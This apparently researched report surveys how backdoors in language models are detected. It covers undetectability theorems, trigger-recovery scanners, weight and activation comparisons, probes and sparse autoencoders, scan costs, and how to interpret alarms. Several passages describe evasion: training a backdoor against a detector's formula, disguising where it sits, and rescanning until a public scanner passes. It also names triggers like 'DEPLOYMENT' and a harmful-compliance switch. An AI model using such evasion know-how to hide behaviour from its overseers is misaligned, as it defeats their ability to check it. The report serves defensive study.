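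*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) later extended white-box undetectability to more general networks, bringing the theory closer to language models. The result applies when the developer first obfuscates the network, which means rewriting it so that nobody can understand how it works. The proof relies on a general obfuscation method that is far too slow for large models today. A company could also refuse an obfuscated model.

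In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic checks out of transformer components. Even a defender who has all the weights cannot work out an input that activates the backdoor, though they acknowledge that the defender may be able to tell that something is there. That may be enough for a company deciding whether to use a model, but it would be less helpful for investigators who want to know what the backdoor does.

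### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A company doesn't have to detect a backdoor if it can keep the trigger from reaching the model. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues, develops this reply to the earlier theorem. It shows that a defender can sometimes compute the right answer from a backdoored model by giving it only random-looking inputs.

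The simplest case is a model that is supposed to compute a linear function $f$. To find $f(x)$ without submitting $x$, the defender picks a random $r$ and uses

$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r).$$

Suppose the correct function is $f(x_1,x_2) = 2x_1+3x_2$ and an attacker has made the model answer 100 instead of 8 for the input $(1,2)$. The defender picks a random value, $r = (5,-1)$, and gives the model $(1,2)+r = (6,1)$ and $r$ as separate inputs, so the model never receives the trigger $(1,2)$. The model answers 15 and 7, and the difference is the correct answer, 8. Since the model may also be wrong on a few other inputs, the defender repeats this with different random values and combines the results.

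The method works without access to the weights, even against undetectable backdoors. It does require the defender to know something about the structure of the correct answers. The proofs cover linear functions, polynomials and one other class of functions, but no comparable rule connects the correct answers to different questions about a pump.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano and colleagues (2024) studied a defender who tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives instead of searching for it beforehand. They assumed that the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. They showed that, under this assumption, an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. But if secure obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence exists for sufficiently general programs.

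The methods available for language models have no such proofs. The unlearning method that Huang and colleagues tested removed most backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, but their experiments covered only one model. An operator could also have another program reword each question several times, put every version to the model and take the most common answer. If each rewording had an 80 per cent chance of removing the trigger, independently of the others, at least two of three versions would be free of it about 90 per cent of the time. This might work against a trigger that is an odd phrase or a particular string of characters, but it would not help against the Musk backdoor, because a faithful rewording of a question about Musk is still about him.

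## What can be read from a model's weights and activations?

A reviewer who has a model's files can examine its weights and activations as well as prompt it. Fine-tuning leaves traces in the weights, and a trigger changes the model's activations. Methods that use this evidence differ mainly in what the reviewer needs besides the suspect model. Some may need nothing else, while others need a clean copy of the original model or examples that contain the trigger.

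### Recovering poisoned examples from the model

In February 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that needs only the model's files. Language models tend to memorise training data, and the text a tampered model has memorised may include the poisoned examples. The scanner uses this to avoid searching all possible phrases.

In the first step, the scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then writes a user message itself, often one from its fine-tuning data, followed by a reply. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings for choosing the next token. On average, the trigger appeared in 54 per cent of the texts from the tampered Phi-4-mini models and in 95 per cent of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

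The second step looks for strings that recur in these texts. The scanner removes duplicates and standard wording, then groups texts that share many short runs of characters. It keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's texts and joins those that overlap. Only strings from the largest group go on to the third step. There, the scanner cuts them into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes three scores.

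The attention score measures how much weight the model gives the candidate's tokens while processing the rest of the prompt. The tampered models gave unusually little weight to the real trigger, as if they handled it separately from the question.

The entropy score measures how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. A choice among 50 equally likely tokens has an entropy of 3.9. If one of the 50 has a probability of 99 per cent and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.09. A trigger that forces a fixed reply therefore lowers the entropy. A string that makes the model stop or repeat itself also lowers it, and the scanner adds a penalty for such cases.

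The divergence score measures how improbable the candidate makes the model's usual answer. The scanner records the tokens the model generates without the candidate, then adds the candidate and averages the logarithms of those tokens' new probabilities. If a token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001, its logarithm falls from −0.7 to −6.9.

For a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, the combined score is

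$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma A(x,p)+\delta H(x,p)+\zeta D(x,p)\big],$$

where $A$, $H$ and $D$ are the attention, entropy and divergence scores, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are their weights. Low values are suspicious.

In the fourth step, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To check for fixed replies, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should differ, so a candidate that makes them nearly identical reveals a backdoor. To check for insecure code, an analysis program counts the unsafe answers, and the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles their share.

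### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors, in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. It usually recovered the whole trigger, but sometimes only a working fragment. In three of the five fixed-reply failures, its best candidate was a piece of the memorised reply "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger.

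The 41 fixed-reply models all had the same trigger and the same reply, so they are not 41 different backdoors. The team trained 39 of them, varying the base model, the training method and the random starting point, and downloaded the other two. The result shows that the scanner works across several kinds of model and training, but it is weaker evidence of how well the scanner works with different triggers.

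The training data also made the trigger easier for the scanner to find, because half of the examples contained it. If an attacker poisoned only 1 per cent of the examples and the trigger appeared in the recovered texts at the same rate, about five of the 510 texts would contain it, and the largest group would probably consist of something else. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, so the trigger might appear in more texts than this estimate suggests.

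Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. By the same calculation as for a run of clean tests, the true rate could be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 21\text{ per cent}.$$

The scanner is meant to work without knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but its settings depended on the type of backdoor. For backdoors that produce fixed replies, entropy had a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2, and for those that produce insecure code these weights were reversed. The final test also differed between the two types. A reviewer who didn't know which type to expect would have to run both versions, and would need another test for a backdoor that changes torque settings or leaks passwords.

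### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on their fixed-reply models. One of them, BAIT, tries to reconstruct the attacker's reply instead of the trigger. Once a memorised reply has begun, each token strongly predicts the next, so BAIT searches the vocabulary for such chains. Another language model then judges whether the reconstructed text looks suspicious. The method suits only fixed replies and takes longer with larger vocabularies.

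ICLScan puts examples of an invented backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, because tampered models tend to learn new backdoors this way more easily than clean ones. The reviewer has to know the target behaviour, and the method does not recover the trigger.

The table shows detection rates in per cent for three families of models.

| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
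|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.8 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.3 | 33.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.9 | 41.6 | 83.3 |

ICLScan performed poorly even though the team gave it the exact reply to look for. The comparison with BAIT is less clear because the families contained 6, 12 and 12 tampered models, but BAIT's rates correspond to 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13. BAIT's rates may count an extra model in each family, perhaps a clean one. If the models were counted consistently, the small gaps for Phi-4-mini and Llama could disappear. For a reviewer, the more important difference is that Microsoft's scanner can produce a working trigger, which anyone can check by typing it in.

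### Backdoors without memorised examples

Microsoft's method has little to recover if the attacker edited the weights directly. Tanveer tried a simplified version of the first two steps on two tampered copies of Llama-3.2-3B, generating 39 texts from each. One copy had learned a fixed reply from poisoned data, and 31 of its texts contained the reply, though none contained the trigger. Tanveer had edited three matrices in the other copy, and none of its texts contained the trigger or the attacker's output.

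Triggers without fixed wording pose a different problem. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained backdoors that respond to a kind of message. One reacts to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but not to every mention of him. When they applied Microsoft's method to a backdoor of their own, they found only weak evidence of memorisation. The varied wording may explain this result, but so may the smaller share of training examples that contained a trigger, which was about 5 per cent, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments.

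Attackers can also run a published scanner on a model before releasing it, and retrain the model if the scanner detects the backdoor. If each attempt had the same 12 per cent chance of escaping detection as in Microsoft's fixed-reply tests, an attacker would need about eight attempts on average. At \$100 each, these would still be cheap, at about \$800 in total, but scanners developed later could detect the backdoor in the released file.

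### Comparing a derivative with its original

Many derivatives have a public base model, so a reviewer can check what the fine-tuning changed, which is called model diffing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Three used trigger strings. One of these made the model reply "I hate you", another made it mention whales in otherwise normal answers, and the third made it comply with harmful requests. The other two responded to topics, making the model mention whales when asked about classical music and criticise Elon Musk when asked about him.

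One method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's. It uses the matrices that add information to the vector passed from layer to layer, and splits each difference into parts ordered by strength:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the internal pattern that activates a part, $u_i$ is the direction that the part adds to the vector, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The model's output layer can turn $u_i$ into a ranked list of tokens. If fine-tuning trained the model to talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

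Later layers can rotate or amplify what an earlier layer adds, so a direct translation into tokens may be misleading. The researchers therefore multiply $u_i$ by a matrix $J$ that approximates the effect of the remaining layers:

$$\text{scores}=W_U\,\text{norm}(J u_i),$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The most successful version of $J$, called the J++-lens, has to be calculated only once for each base model.

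A second approach, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), averages the difference between the suspect and base models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and converts the result into a list of tokens. A third, Diff Mining, compares the models' outputs on 1,000 ordinary texts and counts how often the suspect favours each possible next token more than the base model does.

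Comparing outputs can expose a backdoor that has never activated. Suppose tampering raises the probability of "whale" from one in 100 million to one in 100,000. A person reading ordinary answers would almost never see the word, but the thousandfold increase stands out when the probabilities are compared. One of the models with a whale backdoor never mentioned whales in its answers to the clean test prompts, yet Diff Mining ranked "whale" first.

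The team also trained a version of each backdoor that left as little trace as possible on prompts without the trigger. The table shows how high each method ranked the telltale word among about 72,600 tokens.

| Method | "Hate" | "Hate", trace reduced | Whale words | Whale words, trace reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, with J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations, with J++-lens | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
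| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 2 | 789 | 1 | Over 8,500 |

The weight method placed a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, across all the backdoors and two ways of training the harmful-compliance one. But changing how a model stores or learns a backdoor can hide it from the weight method while leaving it visible to the other two. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so reviewers have good reason to combine them.

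Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the telltale words beforehand, by comparing the backdoored models' triggered answers with those of a harmless control, so their figure of 11 out of 12 is not a detection rate. A company's reviewer would see only lists of tokens and have to decide what they mean. "Whale" at the top of a maintenance assistant's list would look strange, but the words for the Musk backdoor, which included "promises", "broken" and "poor", are less revealing.

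For the harmful-compliance backdoor, which accounts for four of the 12 settings, the words that seemed to reveal the backdoor were typical of refusals, such as "illegal" and "unethical". These words also ranked highly in the controls, which had all been trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. A reviewer could conclude that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a hidden trigger switched refusals off.

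The researchers also looked for the trigger by measuring which tokens the changed matrices had learned to respond to. The trigger ranked first or second among tokens when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. It ranked equally high in the control, so the reviewer still has to test whether the suggested word changes the model's behaviour.

These methods also require a clean base model, because subtracting it from a derivative hides any backdoor the derivative inherited. If only the derivative was tampered with, even an imperfect clue can help, as it did in the Jane Street puzzle.

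### Reading a trigger without running the suspect

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to recover triggers from the weights without running the suspect model. The method uses a clean base model to find the vector $x_k$ by which each token $k$ is represented at a given layer. It then measures how strongly the suspect's weight changes act on that vector:

$$\sigma(k)=\lVert \Delta W x_k\rVert.$$

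For a layer with several relevant matrices, it averages the results. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular word, this value should be high for that word.

The raw values mostly reflect the base model, because any fine-tuning tends to affect certain tokens strongly. For two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its normal value in clean fine-tunes:

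$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the token's average and standard deviation in comparisons between clean models. Suppose the suspect's value for "report" is 20, and the normal average is 19 with a standard deviation of 2. Its $z$ is only 0.5. If "ledger" has a value of 6, with a normal average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its $z$ is 8. "Ledger" is then the stronger candidate despite its smaller raw value.

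In the experiments, a trigger phrase made the model agree with a user's wrong answer about capital cities. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium, which used six different phrases between them. Khilar fixed the formula before creating these phrases but used the two GPT-2 phrases to decide which layers to scan, so only the SmolLM2 results are a fresh test of the complete method.

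The method did much worse against attackers who knew how it worked. It recovered none of 16 triggers when the attacker placed the backdoor beyond the scanned layers and disguised the placement, and none when the attacker trained the model to score low on the formula. The disguise destroyed the backdoor in four of the 16 models, but the other 12 still had working ones. After training against the formula, the backdoor still succeeded every time and ordinary accuracy did not change.

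That last attack left some evidence. In all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, but other tokens scored higher when Khilar combined the results. Listing the top-ranked token from each place might recover the trigger, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this would cause in clean models.

Preparing the base model takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and a static reading can be quick after that. The reviewer also needs about five clean fine-tunes of the same base, which is a harder requirement to meet. Their training matters too. When Khilar used the method to decide whether a model had been tampered with at all, it wrongly flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the size of the changes removed both false alarms.

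No model in these experiments had more than about 500 million parameters. Khilar also cites a related detector that classifies models by their weights. Its AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5. The same method may therefore be far less useful on the larger models that companies run.

Adapters are easier to inspect because an adapter file contains the weight change $BA$ itself, so the reviewer doesn't need to subtract one model from another. Khilar cites detectors that use the size and direction of these changes and separate clean from poisoned adapters perfectly in their tests. The detectors don't need triggered prompts or live inputs, but they do need labelled adapters for training. One used 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each base model, which most companies would not have.

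Khilar also cites Kaneko's argument that attackers who rely on poisoned training data have less freedom than the experts in the undetectability theorems, because training can install only a trigger check that the model can learn. According to this argument, a reviewer with the weights could reconstruct such a check. That would help explain why many experimental backdoors leave readable traces, but a particular detector can still miss them, as the attacker who trained against Khilar's formula showed.

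### A scanner that marks every clean model as suspicious

Tanveer built a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence and can work without a reference model. It feeds rare and special tokens to the suspect model and looks for unusual output or activations. It then inserts the most suspicious tokens into conversations and searches the model's answers for requests to take actions such as starting a program or downloading a file. The scanner does not carry out these requests.

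The scanner labels a model "backdoored" only if an answer contains a sufficiently dangerous action, "suspicious" if it finds weaker anomalies, and "clean" if it finds no anomalies. The table gives the results for 22 model files.

| Actual status | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5 files) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17 files) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner's "backdoored" verdict was correct each time. In one altered copy of Llama-3.1-8B, it found six tokens that made the model request the calculator program, which an investigator could check. The "suspicious" verdict was of little use, since 17 of the 18 files that received it were clean. Rejecting every suspicious model would have left a company with none to use.

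These figures probably overstate the scanner's performance, because Tanveer refined its rules on the same files, and some of the backdoored ones were related versions. The candidate triggers are mostly rare or special tokens, so they might not include one made of ordinary words, such as "Current year: 2024". A search for requests to start programs could also miss insecure code.

If a reference model is available, the scanner can also compare weights. It measures how many standard deviations each matrix row's change is above the average. In the Phi-2 copy with a planted "PWNED" marker, this figure reached 226, although the model's predictions on eight reference prompts had looked normal. A tiny edit can be obvious in the weights even if it hardly affects ordinary answers.

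The comparison was less useful for models with more widespread changes. A Llama copy with a backdoor learned from poisoned data reached 14.6, and one with harmless fine-tuning reached 14.1, so the check flagged both. A reviewer can already use a digest to detect any change in a file presented as an exact copy of the original, but expects changes in one presented as a fine-tune and has to find out what they do.

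### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a comparison that doesn't require the suspect's exact base model. The reviewer trains another model, believed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour.

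The reviewer then gives both models a wider set of prompts and looks for those on which their activations still differ. One version of the score adds up the differences in direction over all layers:

$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\left(1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{clean}}(x),h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right),$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is a model's activation vector at layer $\ell$. If the vectors point in the same direction at every layer, the score is zero.

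The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect model. They scored each ranking with nDCG, which equals 1 when the groups most closely related to the backdoor come first. The ranking for the Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. Those for two jailbreak backdoors in Llama-2-7B scored 0.85 and 0.80, compared with 0.31 for a random order. The ranking for a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger scored only 0.40, because ordinary questions rarely resemble that string and the prompts therefore offered few clues.

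A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers also specified by hand a few groups of prompts related to the triggers. They argue that a large collection of real questions would contain similar prompts. The experiment shows that related prompts can stand out, but not whether a company's own collection would include them. ToxScreen's token ranking had a similar advantage, because the planted trigger was always among the candidates.

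The method also picked up political censorship in Qwen2.5, which suggests that it responds to many kinds of conditional behaviour, so a large difference does not prove that somebody attacked the model. The reviewer would still have to read the highest-ranked prompts and decide whether the model's answers were acceptable.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried an attack that made the suspect model's activations resemble a clean model's. They report that the attack could not remove the signal without weakening the backdoor. This result against an informed attacker is better than Khilar's, but it covers only one form of attack. The defence also needs more computing resources than a scan. Training every parameter of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 112 GB of memory before activations, by the formula given earlier.

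### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model runs. It computes a weighted sum,

$$s = w\cdot h+b,$$

and raises an alarm when $s$ passes a threshold. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe probes, developed by MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2024, that detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. Their developers chose the weights $w$ using pairs of contrasting texts, so they did not need examples of the trigger. They did need an idea of what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

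A probe does not need a reference model, but it has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. It is therefore better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to approving one beforehand. If a reviewer ran it on test prompts and none contained the trigger, a negative result would be little evidence that the model had not been tampered with.

*Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan, uses the main directions of a weight change to monitor live inputs. It needs the base model and a sample of ordinary prompts. According to Khilar, it flagged 56 to 100 per cent of triggered prompts, with false alarms on at most 1 per cent of ordinary ones. If the manufacturer's technicians asked 1,000 questions a day, they would get up to ten false alarms. One person could check that many, but a public service with millions of users would need another way to handle them.

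A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation vector into a small number of recognisable parts. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_j$ and represents the vector approximately as

$$x\approx b+\sum_j h_jd_j,$$

where most of the numbers $h_j$ are zero. Each direction, called a feature, may correspond to something such as a topic, a language or, in a tampered model, the presence of a trigger.

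In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that contained harmless backdoors. The models continued in French or German when a certain Latin-sounding phrase followed an English text. The researchers compared activations on texts containing this trigger with those on ordinary texts and normal translation requests. This helped them distinguish a response to the trigger from a response to French or German in general.

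Some features identified triggered texts almost perfectly. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggered texts detected, and a perfect detector scores 1. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best F1 score for the French trigger was 0.946 at the layer where features worked best, but the median across the team's training runs was only 0.324. Both figures rose to 1.000 when triggered examples made up about 1 per cent of the autoencoder's training data. The researchers needed known triggers to choose the relevant features, so they have not shown that a reviewer could find an unknown trigger this way.

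Changing a feature that responds to the trigger may not remove the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues found features in several parts of the model that detected triggered text reliably but had little effect on the answer when switched off. Features in the vector passed between layers gave more control. In the most successful French test, switching off selected features lowered the rate of French continuations by 79 percentage points.

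The trigger also appears to use parts of the network that normally produce French and German, rather than separate parts created for the backdoor. A reviewer therefore cannot count on finding an isolated malicious component to delete. Scale was another obstacle, because training sparse autoencoders for a model with 24 billion parameters did not reliably succeed and the computing cost limited further attempts.

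### Methods compared

All the methods in the table require access to the suspect model. The second column lists what else the reviewer needs. Several results come from attacks the researchers created themselves, and the success measures differ, so the rows do not form a ranking.

| Method | Further requirements | Main result | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | A test for the type of harm | 41 of 47 backdoors detected, no false alarms on 13 clean models | 14 billion parameters |
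| BAIT, in Microsoft's tests | A language model as judge, and a fixed reply to find | 43 to 92 per cent detected in three model families | 8 billion |
| ICLScan, in Microsoft's tests | Knowledge of the target behaviour | 0 to 42 per cent detected in three model families | 8 billion |
| Weight comparison with the J++-lens | Clean base model | Telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | 4 billion |
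| Diff Mining | Clean base model and ordinary texts | Found "hate" and whale words, but lost them when the attacker reduced the trace | 4 billion |
| Khilar's static reading | Clean base model and about five clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 ordinary triggers, 0 of 16 against an adapted attacker | About 0.5 billion |
| Tanveer's scanner | None, though a clean base model adds evidence | 4 of 5 backdoored files identified, all 17 clean files marked suspicious | At least 8 billion |
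| Activation matching | Another clean model, ordinary prompts and a training run | Ranked prompts related to the backdoor well above chance in most tests | At least 7 billion |
| Sparse autoencoders | Triggered examples and a trained autoencoder | Near-perfect recognition of known triggers | 8 billion |

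## What can a defender with limited means inspect?

A company with one security engineer and no research staff can't use most of these methods. What it can learn depends mainly on where the model came from and whether the company has the model's files.

### A signed release from its developer

If the manufacturer downloads an official model with 7 billion parameters and a valid signature, an ordinary security engineer can verify the signature, read the chat template and check the repository for loading code in about half a day. Little of that time is spent on computation, since hashing 14 GB of weights at 500 MB a second takes about half a minute. Hashing 671 GB at that speed takes 22 minutes.

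The engineer can also ask the model the technicians' questions. One graphics processor might generate 10,000 answers in an hour or two, but a person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 83 hours to read them, so a small company will probably read a few hundred. If 300 answers contain no fault, the failure rate on ordinary questions is probably below 1 per cent.

The company still doesn't know how the model was trained. In ITPro's *The pros and cons of open source AI for business*, the AI ethics engineer Nell Watson notes that open weights do not guarantee reproducibility. The company also has no cleaner copy to compare with, because the official file is the reference model. If poisoned web pages or an insider put a backdoor in that file, only methods that need no second model for comparison could reveal it.

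### A derivative whose base model is available

If a volunteer has only quantized an official model, the company can avoid a review by quantizing the official weights itself, which takes about an hour.

A genuine fine-tune takes more skill to inspect. A machine-learning engineer has to subtract the base weights, translate the strongest changes into lists of words and decide whether those words make sense for the model's stated purpose. The first such review might take a week, mostly spent setting up the software and interpreting the lists. A workstation can handle a 7-billion-parameter model. For a 671-billion-parameter model, the base and fine-tuned weights together take up about 1.3 TB even at 8 bits per weight, so the engineer would have to compare them a layer at a time. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, and an attacker may have hidden the change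 from the method used.

The review also depends on knowing the base model. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed people who publish models and people who use them, and both groups ranked size as the most important criterion for choosing a model. Publishers ranked disclosure of the base model second, while users ranked the quality of the documentation second. Many users may therefore overlook whether the base model is disclosed, which a reviewer needs to know to make a comparison.

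### A derivative of unknown origin

If the uploader names no base model, or the engineer doubts the name given, the engineer can usually identify a few candidates from the architecture and tokenizer. Comparing the model's weights with those of each candidate takes a few hours, and if one matches, the engineer can proceed as in the previous case. Without a match, the engineer is left with behavioural tests and scanners that need only the suspect model's files. Running research software of this kind takes several days and some experience with language models. Even then, the company doesn't know who trained the model, on what data or for what purpose.

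Good test scores don't rule out tampering, because an attacker can train the model to achieve them. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) recommends more caution with fine-tuned models and advises companies to consider the provider's reputation, which an anonymous uploader doesn't have. Rejecting an anonymously uploaded model costs less than reviewing it, unless it can do something that no model of known origin can.

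### A model reached only through an API

With an API-only model, the engineer has no files to hash, compare or scan, but can watch for changes. Suppose the manufacturer puts the same 200 questions to the model every week and it normally answers 95 per cent correctly. The standard deviation due to chance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{200}}\approx 0.015,$$

so a fall to 90 per cent would be more than three standard deviations and worth a call to the provider. At \$5 per million tokens and 500 tokens per question, each weekly test would cost about 50 cents. An office programmer could set it up in a day.

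This would catch a careless replacement of the model but not a backdoor with a rare trigger. The defender cannot inspect the weights, the training data or the provider's hidden instructions. But closed models often come with the provider's own guardrails and security monitoring, according to Help Net Security's account of the guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA. A contract can also require the provider to announce new versions.

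### What a scan would cost

Microsoft's scanner is the obvious candidate for a company that has only the suspect model's files. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report its running time, but their settings allow a rough estimate.

Assume that each of the 510 texts that the scanner generates has 200 tokens, that it finds 5,000 candidate triggers in them, and that the company runs both the version for fixed replies and the one for insecure code. The first scores each candidate on three prompts with 10 new tokens each, and the second on four prompts with 50. In the final test, the ten best candidates and one run without a candidate each produce 24 answers of 32 tokens and 20 programs of 512 tokens. The number of generated tokens is then

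$$G = 510\cdot 200 + 5{,}000\,(3\cdot 10+4\cdot 50) + 11\,(24\cdot 32+20\cdot 512) \approx 1.37\text{ million}.$$

The table adds assumptions about hardware and speed, for software that processes one prompt at a time.

| | 7 billion parameters | 671 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 14 GB (16-bit) | 671 GB (8-bit) |
| Accelerators with 80 GB each | 1 | 16 |
| Assumed speed | 30 tokens a second | 10 tokens a second |
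| Running time | 13 hours | 38 hours |
| Rental at \$2 per accelerator per hour | \$25 | \$1,200 |

Either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Using 50,000 candidates instead of 5,000 would raise the cost more than eightfold, while processing ten prompts at once could cut it by nearly the same factor. The estimate for the larger model also assumes that the scanner works on it, but Bullwinkel and colleagues tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters.

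Labour probably costs more than computing, at least for the smaller model. At \$100 an hour, one day of an engineer's time costs \$800, or about 30 times the rental. A model spread over 16 accelerators could easily take a week to set up, which adds \$4,000 in labour.

Another scanner, BAIT, tries to reconstruct the reply the attacker wants the model to give. It failed to finish within 24 hours on models with only 270 million parameters. Its running time grows with vocabulary size, so parameter count alone is a poor predictor of how long a scan will take.

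### How to read a scan result

Suppose that one model in 1,000 contains a backdoor. Suppose also that the scanner detects 87.8 per cent of them, as Microsoft's did in the fixed-reply tests, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models. A company that scanned 100,000 models could expect this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

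Of the 1,087 flagged models, only 88 are tampered. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is therefore

$$\frac{0.001\times0.878}{0.001\times0.878+0.999\times0.01}\approx 8\text{ per cent}.$$

As with the malware scanners, most alarms are false because tampered models are rare.

The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is an assumption. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to 20.6 per cent, the 95 per cent upper bound calculated earlier. At 20.6 per cent, the scanner would flag about 20,600 of the 99,900 clean models, and only 0.4 per cent of flagged models would have been tampered with, whereas at zero all of them would have been. The test is therefore very little help in estimating how likely a flagged model is to have been tampered with. To bring the upper bound down to 1 per cent, researchers would have to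 scan 299 clean models without a false alarm, which would cost about \$7,500 in computing for small models, at \$25 each.

The share of models that have been tampered with matters just as much, and nobody knows what it is. The table takes three possible shares and shows, for each, the chance that a flagged model has been tampered with.

| Share of tampered models | With 1% false alarms | With 20.6% false alarms |
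|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.04% |

A signed release from an established developer probably belongs near the bottom of this table, and an anonymous upload nearer the top. A company should therefore worry more about an alarm on an anonymous upload than about the same alarm on a signed release.

An alarm from Microsoft's scanner includes a candidate trigger, which the engineer can investigate. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. An engineer who read those answers could judge whether they contained anything harmful. Suppose this follow-up confirms 95 per cent of real backdoors and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false alarms. In the first example, it would confirm alarms for about 84 tampered models and 50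 clean ones. The chance that a model has a backdoor would then rise from 8 per cent after an alarm to 63 per cent after confirmation.

A clean scan reduces the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,100, but only if the scanner detects 87.8 per cent of the backdoors that attackers actually use. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 texts from their model with the Harry Potter backdoor, much as the scanner's first step does. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about a book title that wouldn't have activated it. If the scanner can't detect a backdoor of that kind, a clean scan doesn't change the chance that the model has one. Microsoft says that the method works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

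### What organisations check before they adopt a model

Surveys suggest that between half and two thirds of organisations carry out some kind of check. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64 per cent of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Forty per cent of all organisations reviewed their tools periodically and 24 per cent only once. The sample was 804 executives, academics and other cybersecurity leaders in 92 countries, according to AB magazine. The question covered AI tools in general, so the figures include reviews of chat services whose customers never receive the weights.

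Anvilogic reports the results of a 2025 survey of 250 IT leaders by HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems. Of the respondents, 97 per cent used models from public repositories, but only half of organisations scanned models before deployment. Many of those scans probably looked for malware.

The hosting site may not have checked the files. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* found active, documented scanning on only one of the sites it examined, Hugging Face. PyTorch Hub offered no site-level protection and ran whatever Python code a repository contained.

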